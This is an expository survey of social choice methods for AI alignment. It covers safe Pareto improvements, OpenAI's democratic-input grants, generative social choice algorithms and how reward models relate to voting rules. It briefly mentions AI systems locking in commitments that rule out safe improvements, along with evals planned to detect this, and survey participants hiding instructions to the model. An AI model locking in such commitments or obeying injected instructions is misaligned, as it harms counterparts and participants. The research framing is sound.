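A game may have several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. If the Demand Game also had an option that let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully whenever both sides demanded it, Aliceland would prefer an improvement that used this option, but Bobbesia would not. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player accept whichever improvement the other side demands, as long as it can't be safely improved further. Such a player often still gains, because the best improvements in bargaining games remove the outcome that hurts everyone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments suggest that allowing payments makes the choice harder, since players can then bargain over how to share the gains.

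The 2021 theory also assumed that principals could not assign probabilities to what their delegates would do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who do assign such probabilities and who submit programs that can react to each other's code. These programs can renegotiate by working out what their default versions would do and, if the result is wasteful, switching to an outcome that is better for both. In the Demand Game, two programs that would have gone to war could both refrain instead, while a program whose opponent would have backed down would still get the desert.

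Agents may still refuse to renegotiate. DiGiovanni warns in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AI systems or the people directing them might lock in commitments that rule out safe improvements, or might weaken the other side's incentive to agree to one. For example, if Aliceland would demand the desert more often once war was impossible, Bobbesia might do better to keep its army. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to test language models for such tendencies, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how it could build the tests.

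## OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grants and generative social choice

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. The grants were a new source of funding for researchers who study how to combine the views of people who disagree. One went to Ariel Procaccia's group at Harvard, which used it to test a method it called generative social choice.

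### The call and the ten teams

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced the programme and defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and then decide transparently. Applicants had a month to propose one. Each winning team had to build a prototype, involve at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October and release its code under an open-source licence. OpenAI listed eight questions about model behaviour, such as when an assistant may give medical advice, and teams could add their own. OpenAI cared more about the processes than the answers and did not promise to follow the results.

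Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries responded, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked ten teams, which presented their work at the company in September. OpenAI had thanked Procaccia, among others, in its original announcement but did not say what he had contributed.

| Team | Method | Academic social choice or economics members |
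|---|---|---|
| Case Law | Experts and members of the public judge example queries, which then serve as precedents | None identified |
| Collective Dialogues | Large online discussions, followed by a search for policy clauses that all subgroups support | None identified |
| Deliberation at Scale | A web app that matches people for conversations, with AI support | None identified |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | A chatbot draws out people's values and arranges them in a "moral graph" | None identified |
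| Energize.AI | A search for proposals with strong support across polarised groups | None identified |
| Generative Social Choice | A language model writes a few statements that represent everyone in proportion | Yes |
| Inclusive.AI | Participants spread voting tokens over statements, to compare voting methods | None identified |
| Rappler | Focus groups in the Philippines, online and in person | None identified |
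| Recursive Public | Online voting on participants' statements, and meetings in person, in Taiwan and elsewhere | None identified |
| Ubuntu-AI | A platform that pays African artists for data about their work | None identified |

OpenAI's record of the September event, *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), also lists Sam Jones as a speaker, with "Harvard Economics" among his affiliations. OpenAI did not list speakers by team, so another team may have had an economist. Most of the speakers came from other fields, such as human-computer interaction, journalism and peace-building.

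In January 2024, OpenAI published what it had learned from the grants. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. The Rappler team had trouble transcribing discussions because speech recognition worked poorly in Filipino languages.

Other lessons concerned how to combine opinions. In every session, the Collective Dialogues team met a small group who thought it wrong to restrict which questions an assistant answers, for any reason. Majority voting overrode them. The team looked for policies that different groups would all support, and each guideline its US participants produced had more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike, even on vaccine information. The team's presenter at the September event had been more cautious about an earlier result of this kind, which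 might only have shown that the issue did not divide the parties much.

The Harvard team wanted a short list of positions, with each large group represented by one it agreed with, rather than a single position that everyone could accept.

### Choosing statements that nobody has written yet

Suppose n people have each written a few paragraphs on some question, and a decision-maker who has time to read only k statements wants the k that best represent them. Earlier platforms such as Polis let participants write short statements and vote on each other's, then report some that represent the main viewpoints. Choosing these statements is like electing a committee, with statements as the candidates. But the platforms can't choose a statement that nobody wrote, even if it would have united a fifth of the participants.

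Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, therefore treated every possible statement on the topic as a candidate. David Parkes, who had worked on mechanism design for AI with one of the 2015 grants, was also a co-author. Their approach extends virtual democracy, in which a model predicts how each person would vote on a new case, by also having a model write the options. It uses a language model to answer two kinds of query:

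- A discriminative query asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement, judging from what that person has written.
- A generative query names a group of people and a number r. It asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. If r is the size of the whole group, this is the statement that its least satisfied member likes best. If r is 1, pleasing one person is enough.

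The researchers then needed to define a representative list of statements, or slate. They began with justified representation, a standard axiom from committee elections. If there are n people and the slate has k statements, then by proportionality a group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one of the statements. The axiom rules out a slate if all the members of a group that size approve of the same statement but none of them approves of anything on the slate.

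This allows very lopsided slates. Suppose three people choose three statements, and two people want more privacy while the third wants more personalisation. A slate with one statement for privacy and two for personalisation passes because everyone approves of something on it, even though two of the three statements represent only one person.

Fish and colleagues fixed this by matching people to statements in groups of equal size, up to rounding. Their axiom, balanced justified representation, requires a matching that leaves no group of at least n/k people who would all rate some possible statement θ or higher but are each matched to a statement they rate below θ. The lopsided slate now fails because one of the two people who want privacy must be matched to a statement for personalisation, and with three people and three places, one person is a large enough group to object.

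Stronger axioms in the literature also exclude the lopsided slate, but they add up each person's ratings for the whole slate, which favours compromises. Suppose two people choose two statements. Each rates their own favourite 3 and the other's favourite 0, and both rate each of two vague compromises 2. The two compromises give each person a total of 4, and the two favourites give each a total of 3. Fish and colleagues prefer the favourites because they want the statements to express people's views precisely, and only the favourites satisfy their axiom.

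### The greedy algorithm

The algorithm fills the slate one statement at a time:

1. Among the people not yet represented, find the statement whose n/k-th highest rating is as high as possible. This takes one generative query.
2. Add it to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the n/k people who rate it highest, match them to it and remove them.
4. Repeat until the slate has k statements.

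Here is an invented example with six people, two places on the slate and ratings from 0 to 4. For simplicity, only three statements are possible:

| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dan | Eve | Fay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let users delete their data | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Never give false information | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Balance privacy and usefulness | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |

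Each statement should represent three people, so the algorithm compares the statements by their third-highest ratings. These are 4, 3 and 3, so it picks the statement on deleting data and removes Ann, Ben and Cat. Among the other three people, the third-highest ratings are 0, 3 and 2, so it picks the statement on false information. Everybody is matched to a statement they rate 3 or 4.

The two statements with the highest total ratings are the compromise and the statement on deleting data. Dan, Eve and Fay rate both at 2 or less, but all three would give the statement on false information at least a 3. They are half of the group and deserve one of the two places, so choosing those two statements would violate the axiom.

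If the model answers every query perfectly, the algorithm always satisfies the axiom. To see why, suppose a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement θ or higher. At the start of the first round in which the algorithm removes any of them, the whole group is still present, so that statement is a candidate whose n/k-th highest rating is at least θ. The algorithm chooses a statement that does at least as well, so everyone it removes in that round, including anyone from the group, rates the chosen statement at least θ.

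The guarantee covers every possible statement, including ones that nobody has thought of. But it protects only one member of each group, and the others may be matched to statements they like much less.

A generative query about many people also needs a very long prompt. Fish and colleagues proved that such large queries are unavoidable in the worst case. If each query can cover only an eighth of the participants, any algorithm that always satisfies the axiom needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with n. However, their worst case makes the implausible assumption that for every set of people of a certain size, some statement appeals to exactly those people.

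When opinions have more structure, a random sample is enough. The researchers measured structure by the VC dimension d, a concept from learning theory. Here, d is the size of the largest set of people such that, for every subset, some statement appeals to that subset and to nobody else in the set. If people and statements are points in a three-dimensional space of opinions, and people prefer statements that are closer to them, d is 4. The required sample size is proportional to k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where δ is the accepted probability of failure. This does not depend on n, so the method could in principle work for a whole country. But for five statements, d = 4 and a failure probability of one in a million, the formula gives about 12,000, which must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant, so the result does not help with a survey of 100 people.

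### The pilot on chatbot personalisation

The team tested the method on the first of OpenAI's eight questions, how far chatbots should adapt to a user's tastes and preferences. On 1 and 2 November 2023, it recruited 100 US residents through the survey platform Prolific, with a mix of ages, genders and races that matched the population. Participants read background material, answered four questions in their own words and rated how well each of six example statements captured their full opinion, on a five-level scale from "not at all" to "perfectly". At the September event, Manuel Wüthrich had explained that the team no longer asked people simply to approve or disapprove because the wording of the question then determines where approval begins.

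For discriminative queries, the team used the base version of GPT-4, before any RLHF. The model predicted a person's next rating from a prompt containing that person's answers and example ratings. To test the predictions, the researchers hid one of each person's six ratings at a time. The predictions were usually within one level of the true rating, though too close to the middle of the scale.

Generative queries were harder. When the researchers gave GPT-4 everyone's views in one prompt, its statements were often bland and depended on details such as the order of the participants. Changing r, the number of people the statement had to please, also had little effect. The team got better results by picking a person at random, finding the five to fifteen others whose predicted views were closest, and asking for a statement for that group. They generated several candidates in this and other ways,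 then used discriminative queries to choose the best. Four of the five final statements came from the small-group method.

Four of the five statements on the slate were about privacy and users' control over their data, and the fifth was about avoiding false information. A method that represents people proportionally should repeat a popular theme, and 72 of the 100 participants had raised privacy or control in their own answers, although the team had not mentioned either in its introduction.

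The team then showed the slate to a new sample of 100 US residents, who rated all five statements. It matched 20 people to each statement, maximizing the total of their ratings for the statements they were matched to. Seventy-five people said their matched statement captured their opinion "perfectly", and 18 said "mostly". Nobody rated another statement higher than the one they were matched to. Of the seven who felt less well represented, four did not trust companies to respect their privacy choices or keep their data safe.

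These ratings are the strongest evidence for the method because they came from people and did not depend on GPT-4's predictions. But Fish and colleagues had no rival slate for comparison, and people largely agreed on the topic. One of the six example statements in the first survey, which said that users should always be able to opt out of personalisation, captured the opinion of 49 of the 100 participants "perfectly", even though GPT-4 had written it without seeing anyone's answers. The two samples are not strictly comparable, because the first group had thought about the topic for longer before rating anything, but a slate of five such generic statements might also have scored well. The pilot also had only 200 participants, while OpenAI had asked for at least 500.

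Fish and colleagues did not think their process was ready for high-stakes decisions. A participant could hide instructions to the model in a survey answer, and the model's biases could distort the slate. Nobody can fully check how a language model arrives at a statement, which may make people reluctant to accept the result. The second survey partly addresses this, since people can reject a slate that doesn't represent them. Participants could also propose and vote on statements themselves, but that would be harder to scale.

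### When the model makes mistakes

The guarantee of 2023 assumed perfect answers, and GPT-4's were not perfect. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the subtitle "The Next Generation" that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, worked out how much of the guarantee survives. They described the model's errors by four numbers:

- β is the most by which a predicted rating can be wrong.
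- γ is the share of the best possible number of supporters that a generated statement is sure to reach.
- δ is how far those supporters' ratings may fall short of the requested level.
- μ measures how far the model falls short of the allowed length. At μ = 0.8, it competes only with statements of up to 80% of that length.

Their algorithm starts at the highest rating and works down, adding a statement whenever enough people would rate it at the current level. The simplest version can fail badly if predictions are even slightly wrong. The model may find a statement that people like just enough, underestimate their ratings, and reject it. In the worst case, everyone ends up with a statement they give the lowest rating. The improved version also searches at each level for statements that people would like even more, so that a good statement still passes if the model underestimates its ratings.

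With this change, the algorithm still protects any group at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size. If all its members would rate some statement at or above a given level, they won't all be matched to statements they rate more than 2β + δ below that level. For example, suppose 100 people share five places and rate statements from 1 to 5. With perfect answers, any 20 people are enough to claim a place. If γ = 0.8, β = 1 and there are no other errors, a group needs 25 people, and they may still all be matched to statements they rate 3 when they agree on one they would rate 5.

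That is a large loss on a scale with five levels, and the guarantee for GPT-4 could be even weaker, because its predictions in the pilot were usually, but not always, within one level. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on 2β + δ in the worst case. In simulations with random errors, their algorithm did much better than the bound.

They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. With 80 people and a 160-word limit, for example, a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. A view shared by 90% of people gets 90% of the words, which the algorithm divides among as many statements as are useful.

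The researchers built a system called PROSE on this algorithm, using GPT-4o, and tested it on patients' reviews of birth control and obesity drugs and on residents' suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with several alternatives, including a single prompt that asked GPT-4o for a proportional slate. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Data | PROSE | One prompt with everyone's text | One prompt with only the topic |
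|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Obesity | 3.39 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

PROSE had the highest average on every dataset. On the obesity dataset, its lead over the prompt without reviews was small and not statistically significant at the 5% level.

GPT-4o rated these slates, rather than patients or residents. It used a different and more expensive prompt than the one inside PROSE, so that the system would not be evaluated with its own ratings. The two sets of ratings had a fairly low correlation. This makes the evaluation more independent, but it also casts doubt on the ratings, since two good predictions of the same people's views should largely agree.

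### From a slate to one statement

The *Journal of the ACM* published the original work in 2026, and other researchers have adopted the term. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats generative social choice as a field and describes a way to build a fair statement token by token. Some of the Harvard group later used voting axioms to study reward models, and Halpern and colleagues survey that work.

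A slate can represent opposing groups without containing any statement they agree on. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), which Procaccia also co-authored, studies how to choose a single statement. It starts from the Habermas machine, a system published in *Science* in 2024 that helps a group deliberate. The machine generates 16 statements at a time, predicts how each member would rank them, and keeps the winner under the Schulze voting rule. The members themselves then rank four such winners, and the same rule picks the final statement.

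The Schulze method follows majorities, so even a narrow majority can override everyone else. Chooi and colleagues instead require that the chosen statement lie in the proportional veto core, the set of statements that no group can veto. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced the idea in 1981. A group that makes up 30% of the people can veto a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. The larger the group, the fewer alternatives its members need to prefer.

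Because the number of possible statements is unlimited, the researchers measure these percentages by how often a language model produces each statement. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. If 2% of the people object to the insult, they can veto it by preferring more than 98% of the model's output to it, and the neutral summaries make up 99%. The Schulze voting method treats the neutral summaries as clones, so their number doesn't matter, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it.

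Because a statement outside the core may still be close to it, Chooi and colleagues add a margin ε to the share of alternatives that a group must prefer, which makes vetoes harder. For any positive ε, there are statements that no group can veto. To prove this, they let the n people take turns, each striking out the remaining statements they like least, up to a share (1 − ε)/n of the model's output. This leaves a share ε of the output, and no group can veto any statement in it.

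The practical algorithm needs only a sample of people and statements. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows with 1/ε², where ε is the margin, so halving the margin takes about four times as many queries. This number doesn't depend on the size of the population, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

Chooi and colleagues tested this on opinions that ChatGPT had written for invented people. Schulze and plurality voting sometimes chose statements far outside the core. A language model asked to write a common-ground statement usually produced one close to the core, but did significantly worse when it was poorly matched to the population. The voting procedure therefore seems most useful as protection against such a mismatch. It can't protect against an unfair choice of model, however, because the model's output determines how much influence a veto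 has. Chooi and colleagues accept that people must find the model's distribution of statements fair. If a company used the method to govern its own products, it would have to let others check the model, or perhaps choose it.

### OpenAI's follow-up and the charge of publicity

In January 2024, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in its models. Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, said in a talk three months later (OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, 2024) that the team was incorporating several grant prototypes into OpenAI's development and deployment processes. He did not say which prototypes, or name a deployed model that any of them had changed.

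The Harvard pilot shows why that step is difficult. OpenAI had limited its list to questions about model behaviour because it could test changes in behaviour directly. But four of the five statements on the slate mainly concern what data a chatbot collects or keeps and who controls that data. To satisfy them, OpenAI would have to change its product and privacy policy, not just train a model to respond differently.

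When the new team was announced, a VentureBeat reporter asked whether the effort was more than a "PR stunt" by a company under growing scrutiny from regulators. Some features of the programme support the suspicion. The ten grants cost only $1 million in total, OpenAI helped choose both the teams and the questions, and it could ignore every result. In his talk, Lee also gave self-interested reasons for sharing control. He said that models that behave as the public wants are less likely to provoke severe legislation, and that models that suit local values should sell better.

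Lee and his colleague Tyna Eloundou responded to the reporter by emphasizing how hard the task was. Eloundou acknowledged that many would call it a "moonshot" and promised that the team would do its best. Lee compared it to democracy, which takes continual effort and is never finished. He added that outside teams could help OpenAI notice what it was missing. The reporter remained unsure about the motive but welcomed the attempt.

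OpenAI gave a more specific answer in its original call. It named "participation washing", consulting people only for show, as a danger for applicants to guard against, and described the experiments as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. The open-source rule also let others use the results whatever OpenAI did with them. The Harvard team published its participants' full responses, and its methods have developed well beyond the pilot. This is good evidence that the grants paid for real research, but it doesn't answer the charge about power, because OpenAI kept the right to decide what to do with the results.

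## The 2024 position paper on social choice and alignment

OpenAI's grants paid for ten separate experiments, and by 2023 other researchers were also applying voting theory to RLHF, often independently of one another. Vincent Conitzer and eleven co-authors set out a programme for this work in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper at ICML 2024. They went through the decisions developers make when training a model on human feedback and described what social choice theory could contribute to each, without proving theorems or running experiments.

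The paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, which Conitzer organised with Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday and Open Philanthropy helped to fund. The workshop's website lists 27 participants, including nine of the twelve authors. This table groups the authors by background, which is approximate because the paper gives only their affiliations:

| Background | Authors |
|---|---|
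| Voting theory and game theory | Conitzer and Tewolde (Carnegie Mellon), Holliday (Berkeley), Pacuit (Maryland), Zwicker (Union College) |
| AI alignment | Freedman and Russell (Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley) |
| Training language models | Lambert (Allen Institute for AI), Schoelkopf (EleutherAI) |
| Philosophy and other fields | Heitzig (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research), Jacobs (Ghent), Mossé (Berkeley) |

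The first version, from April 2024, had the milder title *Social Choice for AI Alignment*. Technical work was already under way by then. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) report that they started in September 2023, before the workshop, and cite nine independent papers that had linked social choice to RLHF since then. The position paper therefore did more to state the programme publicly than to start the research. The workshop's organisers also kept it going, and the page for the 2025 meeting in Detroit lists one of the paper's proposals as its first topic.

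### Whose feedback, and in what form

Conitzer and colleagues would ideally have developers take account of everyone an AI system affects. Since developers can't ask everyone, they could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. People could also elect representatives, or pass their say to somebody they trust, who could pass it on again. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. In practice, researchers had mostly hired annotators through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

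Voting theorists usually require anonymity, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether anonymity should apply to feedback, since some annotators have more experience than others and some may influence each other.

The paper argues that feedback should be natural to give, informative and usable in training. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would be easy and yield usable data, but it would reveal nothing about what they want. Free-text comments are informative, but developers could not train on them directly. The paper suggests letting each person choose a format and fine-tuning a language model to turn whatever they write into numerical ratings. That would give the converting model a lot of influence, because its interpretation of a comment would determine the ratings recorded for that person.

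### Two places to combine judgments

In ordinary RLHF, developers often have one annotator judge each set of responses and then fit a single reward model to everyone's answers. Conitzer and colleagues propose an explicit voting step, and call the result reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. One place for this step is before the reward model:

1. Several people, a jury, rank the same responses to a prompt.
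2. A voting rule turns their rankings into one collective ranking.
3. Developers train the reward model on the collective rankings.

If a jury voted like the 23 voters in the paper's example, Borda count would choose C, instant runoff A and ranked pairs B, so developers would have to decide which result the reward model should learn. This explicit voting step requires more human feedback than ordinary RLHF, since a jury of five has to supply five rankings for every prompt. It also provides no guarantees about responses that no jury ranked.

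The other place is between fitting the reward model and training the policy. Here developers fit a reward model ψ for individuals, which predicts how a person with features f would rate response y to prompt x. They then generate N sets of features that together represent the population, and compute the reward for training the policy as

r(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y)),

where W is a rule for combining ratings. Here is an invented example with three groups of equal size:

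| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |

If W takes the average, the policy learns to prefer A. If W takes the lowest rating, it learns to prefer B.

Developers can use this method to correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators by choosing simulated people to match the population. However, ψ will probably predict worst for groups that supplied few annotators, which are the groups the correction is supposed to help.

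The paper also describes systems that need no reward. Simulated people can vote on candidate responses, and the winning response becomes a training example. A system could also hold such a vote whenever a user sends a prompt, much as the Moral Machine system was meant to do for each new dilemma. With 10 candidate responses and 100 simulated voters, that would take 1,000 predicted ratings per prompt.

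### Clones, strategic answers and inconsistent majorities

An election has a list of candidates, but in RLHF it is unclear what people are voting on. The alternatives could be the few responses an annotator sees, all possible responses, or probability distributions over responses. Distributions might be fairer on controversial questions, where any single answer leaves out something one side considers important.

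When the alternatives are responses, many will be near-copies of each other, and under some voting rules adding such a clone changes the winner. Conitzer and colleagues warn that the Borda count, which standard RLHF can implicitly follow, is badly affected. Suppose 52 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, so A wins. Developers then add B′, a slightly worse version of B:

| Annotators | Ranking, best first |
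|---|---|
| 52 | A, B, B′ |
| 48 | B, B′, A |

B now gets 148 Borda points and A only 104, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Annotators may also misreport their views to influence the result. Suppose an annotator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to rate it 6. Answering 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4 but leaves the median at 6. Using the median removes the incentive to lie if each person only wants the combined rating to be as close as possible to their honest rating. This condition may fail in RLHF, where an annotator might care about the policy's behaviour on many other prompts.

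Even honest and consistent people can produce an inconsistent collective view. In another of the paper's examples, everyone agrees that a model should give a response only if it is both safe and helpful:

| | Safe? | Helpful? | Give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluator 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

One standard remedy is to choose the consistent set of answers closest to what the evaluators said. But if closeness is measured by counting disagreements, each evaluator's own set of answers is equally close in this case, so developers would still need a way to break the tie.

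Individual people can be inconsistent too, especially on hard moral questions. Conitzer and colleagues are wary of correcting for this, because people may have no "true" preference underneath and a developer could use supposed corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

### What the impossibility theorems imply

Six months earlier, in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from the same theory, inferring from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule could train a model while treating all annotators equally. The theorem does not show this, since the Borda count treats everyone equally and, of Arrow's conditions, violates only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Developers still have to decide which of those conditions matters least for their purpose.

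Mishra is right that reasonable voting rules can pick different winners. In one example, 30% of annotators rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, 45% in the order 2, 3, 1, and 25% in the order 3, 1, 2. Plurality voting elects response 2, while a runoff between the top two elects response 1. (Mishra's text swaps the two winners.) Two companies using different rules could therefore train different models from annotators with the same views. This is enough to support Mishra's recommendation that developers publish their voting rules, even without Arrow's theorem.

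Mishra's second argument uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. The theorem states that no rule can handle every set of preferences, respect unanimity and let at least two people each decide something that concerns only them. Suppose an assistant can tell crude jokes to Ann, to Ben or to nobody. Ann would prefer that nobody hear them, but would rather hear them herself than have Ben hear them. Ben's first choice is for Ann to hear them, his second is to hear them himself, and his last is for nobody to hear them.

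- Ann may decide what she hears, so "nobody" beats "Ann".
- Ben may decide what he hears, so "Ben" beats "nobody".
- Both prefer "Ann" to "Ben", so "Ann" beats "Ben".

Sen proved that some sets of preferences cause conflicts in which every option loses to another. Mishra concludes from this theorem that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. But Sen did not prove that all sets of preferences cause such conflicts, and Mishra's own example contains none. In it, two annotators rank three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2 and 2, 3, 1. They agree only that 3 is better than 1. The collective ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both this agreement and the individual rights that Mishra assigns.

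In the joke example, the conflict arises because Ann and Ben each care what the other hears. A developer can refuse to act on such wishes and let each user control their own answers. This partly supports Mishra's other recommendation, to build models for particular groups. Conitzer and colleagues also consider separate systems, but warn that these could divide people unnecessarily and come into conflict with each other.

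### Where elections and RLHF differ

Dai and Fleisig wrote *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) at the same time as the position paper. They reject the view that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input hopeless. They worry instead about applying social choice definitions to RLHF unchanged, since a reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged. They therefore separate the problem of predicting how people would judge new responses from the problem of combining the judgments of people who disagree. They found that research on RLHF had dealt almost entirely with prediction.

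The position paper restates several axioms so that they also cover people and responses outside the data. A vector a describes a prompt together with a response, and person i has a vector of weights θ_i, so the person's reward is the weighted sum θ_i · a. Unanimity now means that if everyone in the population has a reward for a that exceeds their reward for a′ by more than some margin ε, the reward model must also score a more than ε above a′. An ordinary voting rule has to satisfy unanimity only for the ballots it receives.

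Their version of Condorcet consistency is less successful. It requires a to score higher than a′ if the population's average reward for a is higher by more than ε, and they describe this as capturing majority preference. But if 60% of people favour a by 1 point and 40% favour a′ by 3 points, the average favours a′ by 0.6, although most people prefer a. The axiom is utilitarian because it compares averages, so a rule can satisfy it while overriding a majority.

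Dai and Fleisig also worry less about strategic answers than Conitzer and colleagues, because the final output is a function that scores a very large number of responses. They cite work on a simpler learning problem in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the result substantially. This is reassuring when annotators work alone, but less so when organised groups can join a public consultation.

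In *Representative Social Choice* (2024), Qiu uses learning theory to address limited data, treating the annotations as a random sample of people and issues. If each issue has two options, the policy that agrees most often with the sample does nearly as well as possible for the whole population. Apart from logarithmic factors, the required sample size grows with 1/ε², where ε is the accepted error, and with the complexity of the policies to choose from. With three or more options, impossibility results like Arrow's apply. The guarantee also depends on random sampling, and hired annotators who judge hand-picked prompts are not a random sample of either people or issues.

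### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to a premise of much of this work, that an AI system should satisfy people's combined preferences. The usual formal argument for the premise is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose every person and the AI maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the AI respects unanimity. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

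U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + … + w_nU_n(x).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have such utilities. Preferences change, and people often cannot rank options that serve different values. People also construct their preferences from values and reasons, so the preferences are at best evidence of what matters to them.

Annotators often don't report their own preferences. Someone who picks the response that better follows the instructions is judging it by a standard, and may not personally want that response. Giving every such judgment equal weight can be harmful. If most annotators fail to notice some form of discrimination, a model trained on their answers will probably reproduce it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected by a harm, or letting copyright holders veto a model that copies their stories, even if most users would enjoy the model. More generally,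 they want AI systems to follow standards that suit the systems' roles and that the people affected have negotiated.

A social choice researcher can accept much of this. The field also studies how to combine judgments, grades and probabilities, and the example of the safe and helpful response involves judgments. Vetoes and extra weight for those affected are also rules for combining views. Conitzer and colleagues propose treating ethical principles as the voters. People would say how well each response satisfies each principle on a fixed list, and the system would learn to apply the principles and combine the results.

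People will also disagree about which standards to adopt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where negotiation fails, AI systems could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on. Someone would still have to predict what each person would accept and decide whose objections count, which is again a collective choice problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves include social choice among the tools their alternative needs.

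Part of the objection remains, because voting theory cannot settle whether a developer should ask annotators what they enjoy, what follows the instructions or what is right. Each question could produce a different model. Researchers are often vague about this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

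*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a non-negotiable floor that would rule out acting on many preferences people actually have. People could still vote among the options the floor allowed, as in Francesca Rossi's 2015 project, but whoever set the floor would decide some of the most disputed questions before anyone voted.

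## Testing reward learning against voting axioms

The position paper proposed axioms for learning from human feedback. Ariel Procaccia's group at Harvard and several other teams have worked out which axioms RLHF violates and tried to fix the violations.

### The Borda count inside Bradley–Terry

The simplest case has one prompt and a fixed set of responses. Annotators compare all pairs equally often and so many times that chance plays no role, and the reward model can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that, under these conditions, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by their Borda scores.

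Write P(y beats z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z. At the scores that minimise the loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score r(y) is zero. This gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z),

where a comparison of y with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is the share of comparisons that the fitted model predicts y will win. A higher r(y) always means a higher predicted share, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score.

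The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and others restated it later. They all assumed that the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes how often each alternative wins. A 2009 paper by Anderson and three co-authors came closest to the version above, which doesn't need that assumption. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2023. The general version matters for alignment because the formula usually fails when annotators disagree about values, but the fit still computes Borda scores.

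Suppose 100 annotators judge the responses A, B and B′, where B′ is a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Sixty of them rank A above B above B′, and forty rank B above B′ above A. If developers collect comparisons of A and B only, A's fitted score is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If they add B′ and have everyone judge all three pairs, the result changes:

| Response | Comparisons won, out of 200 | Fitted score |
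|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 |
| B | 140 | 0.31 |
| B′ | 40 | −1.24 |

B now leads, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B. The majority ranking is A, B, B′, so the fit violates pairwise majority consistency. The example also shows the sensitivity to clones that Conitzer and colleagues warned about. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time (the true figure is 40%) and beats B′ 82% of the time (the true figure is 100%). The two errors cancel out in B's total.

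With β = 0.1 and a starting model that produces A and B equally often, a policy trained on the original scores produces A about 58 times as often as B. After the paraphrase enters the data, the policy produces B about 21 times as often as A.

Ranking by Borda score can be reasonable because it favours responses that do well against many alternatives. A widely acceptable compromise can then beat a response that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes, though critics object that this rewards blandness. In the example, however, B wins only because the data include a worse version of B.

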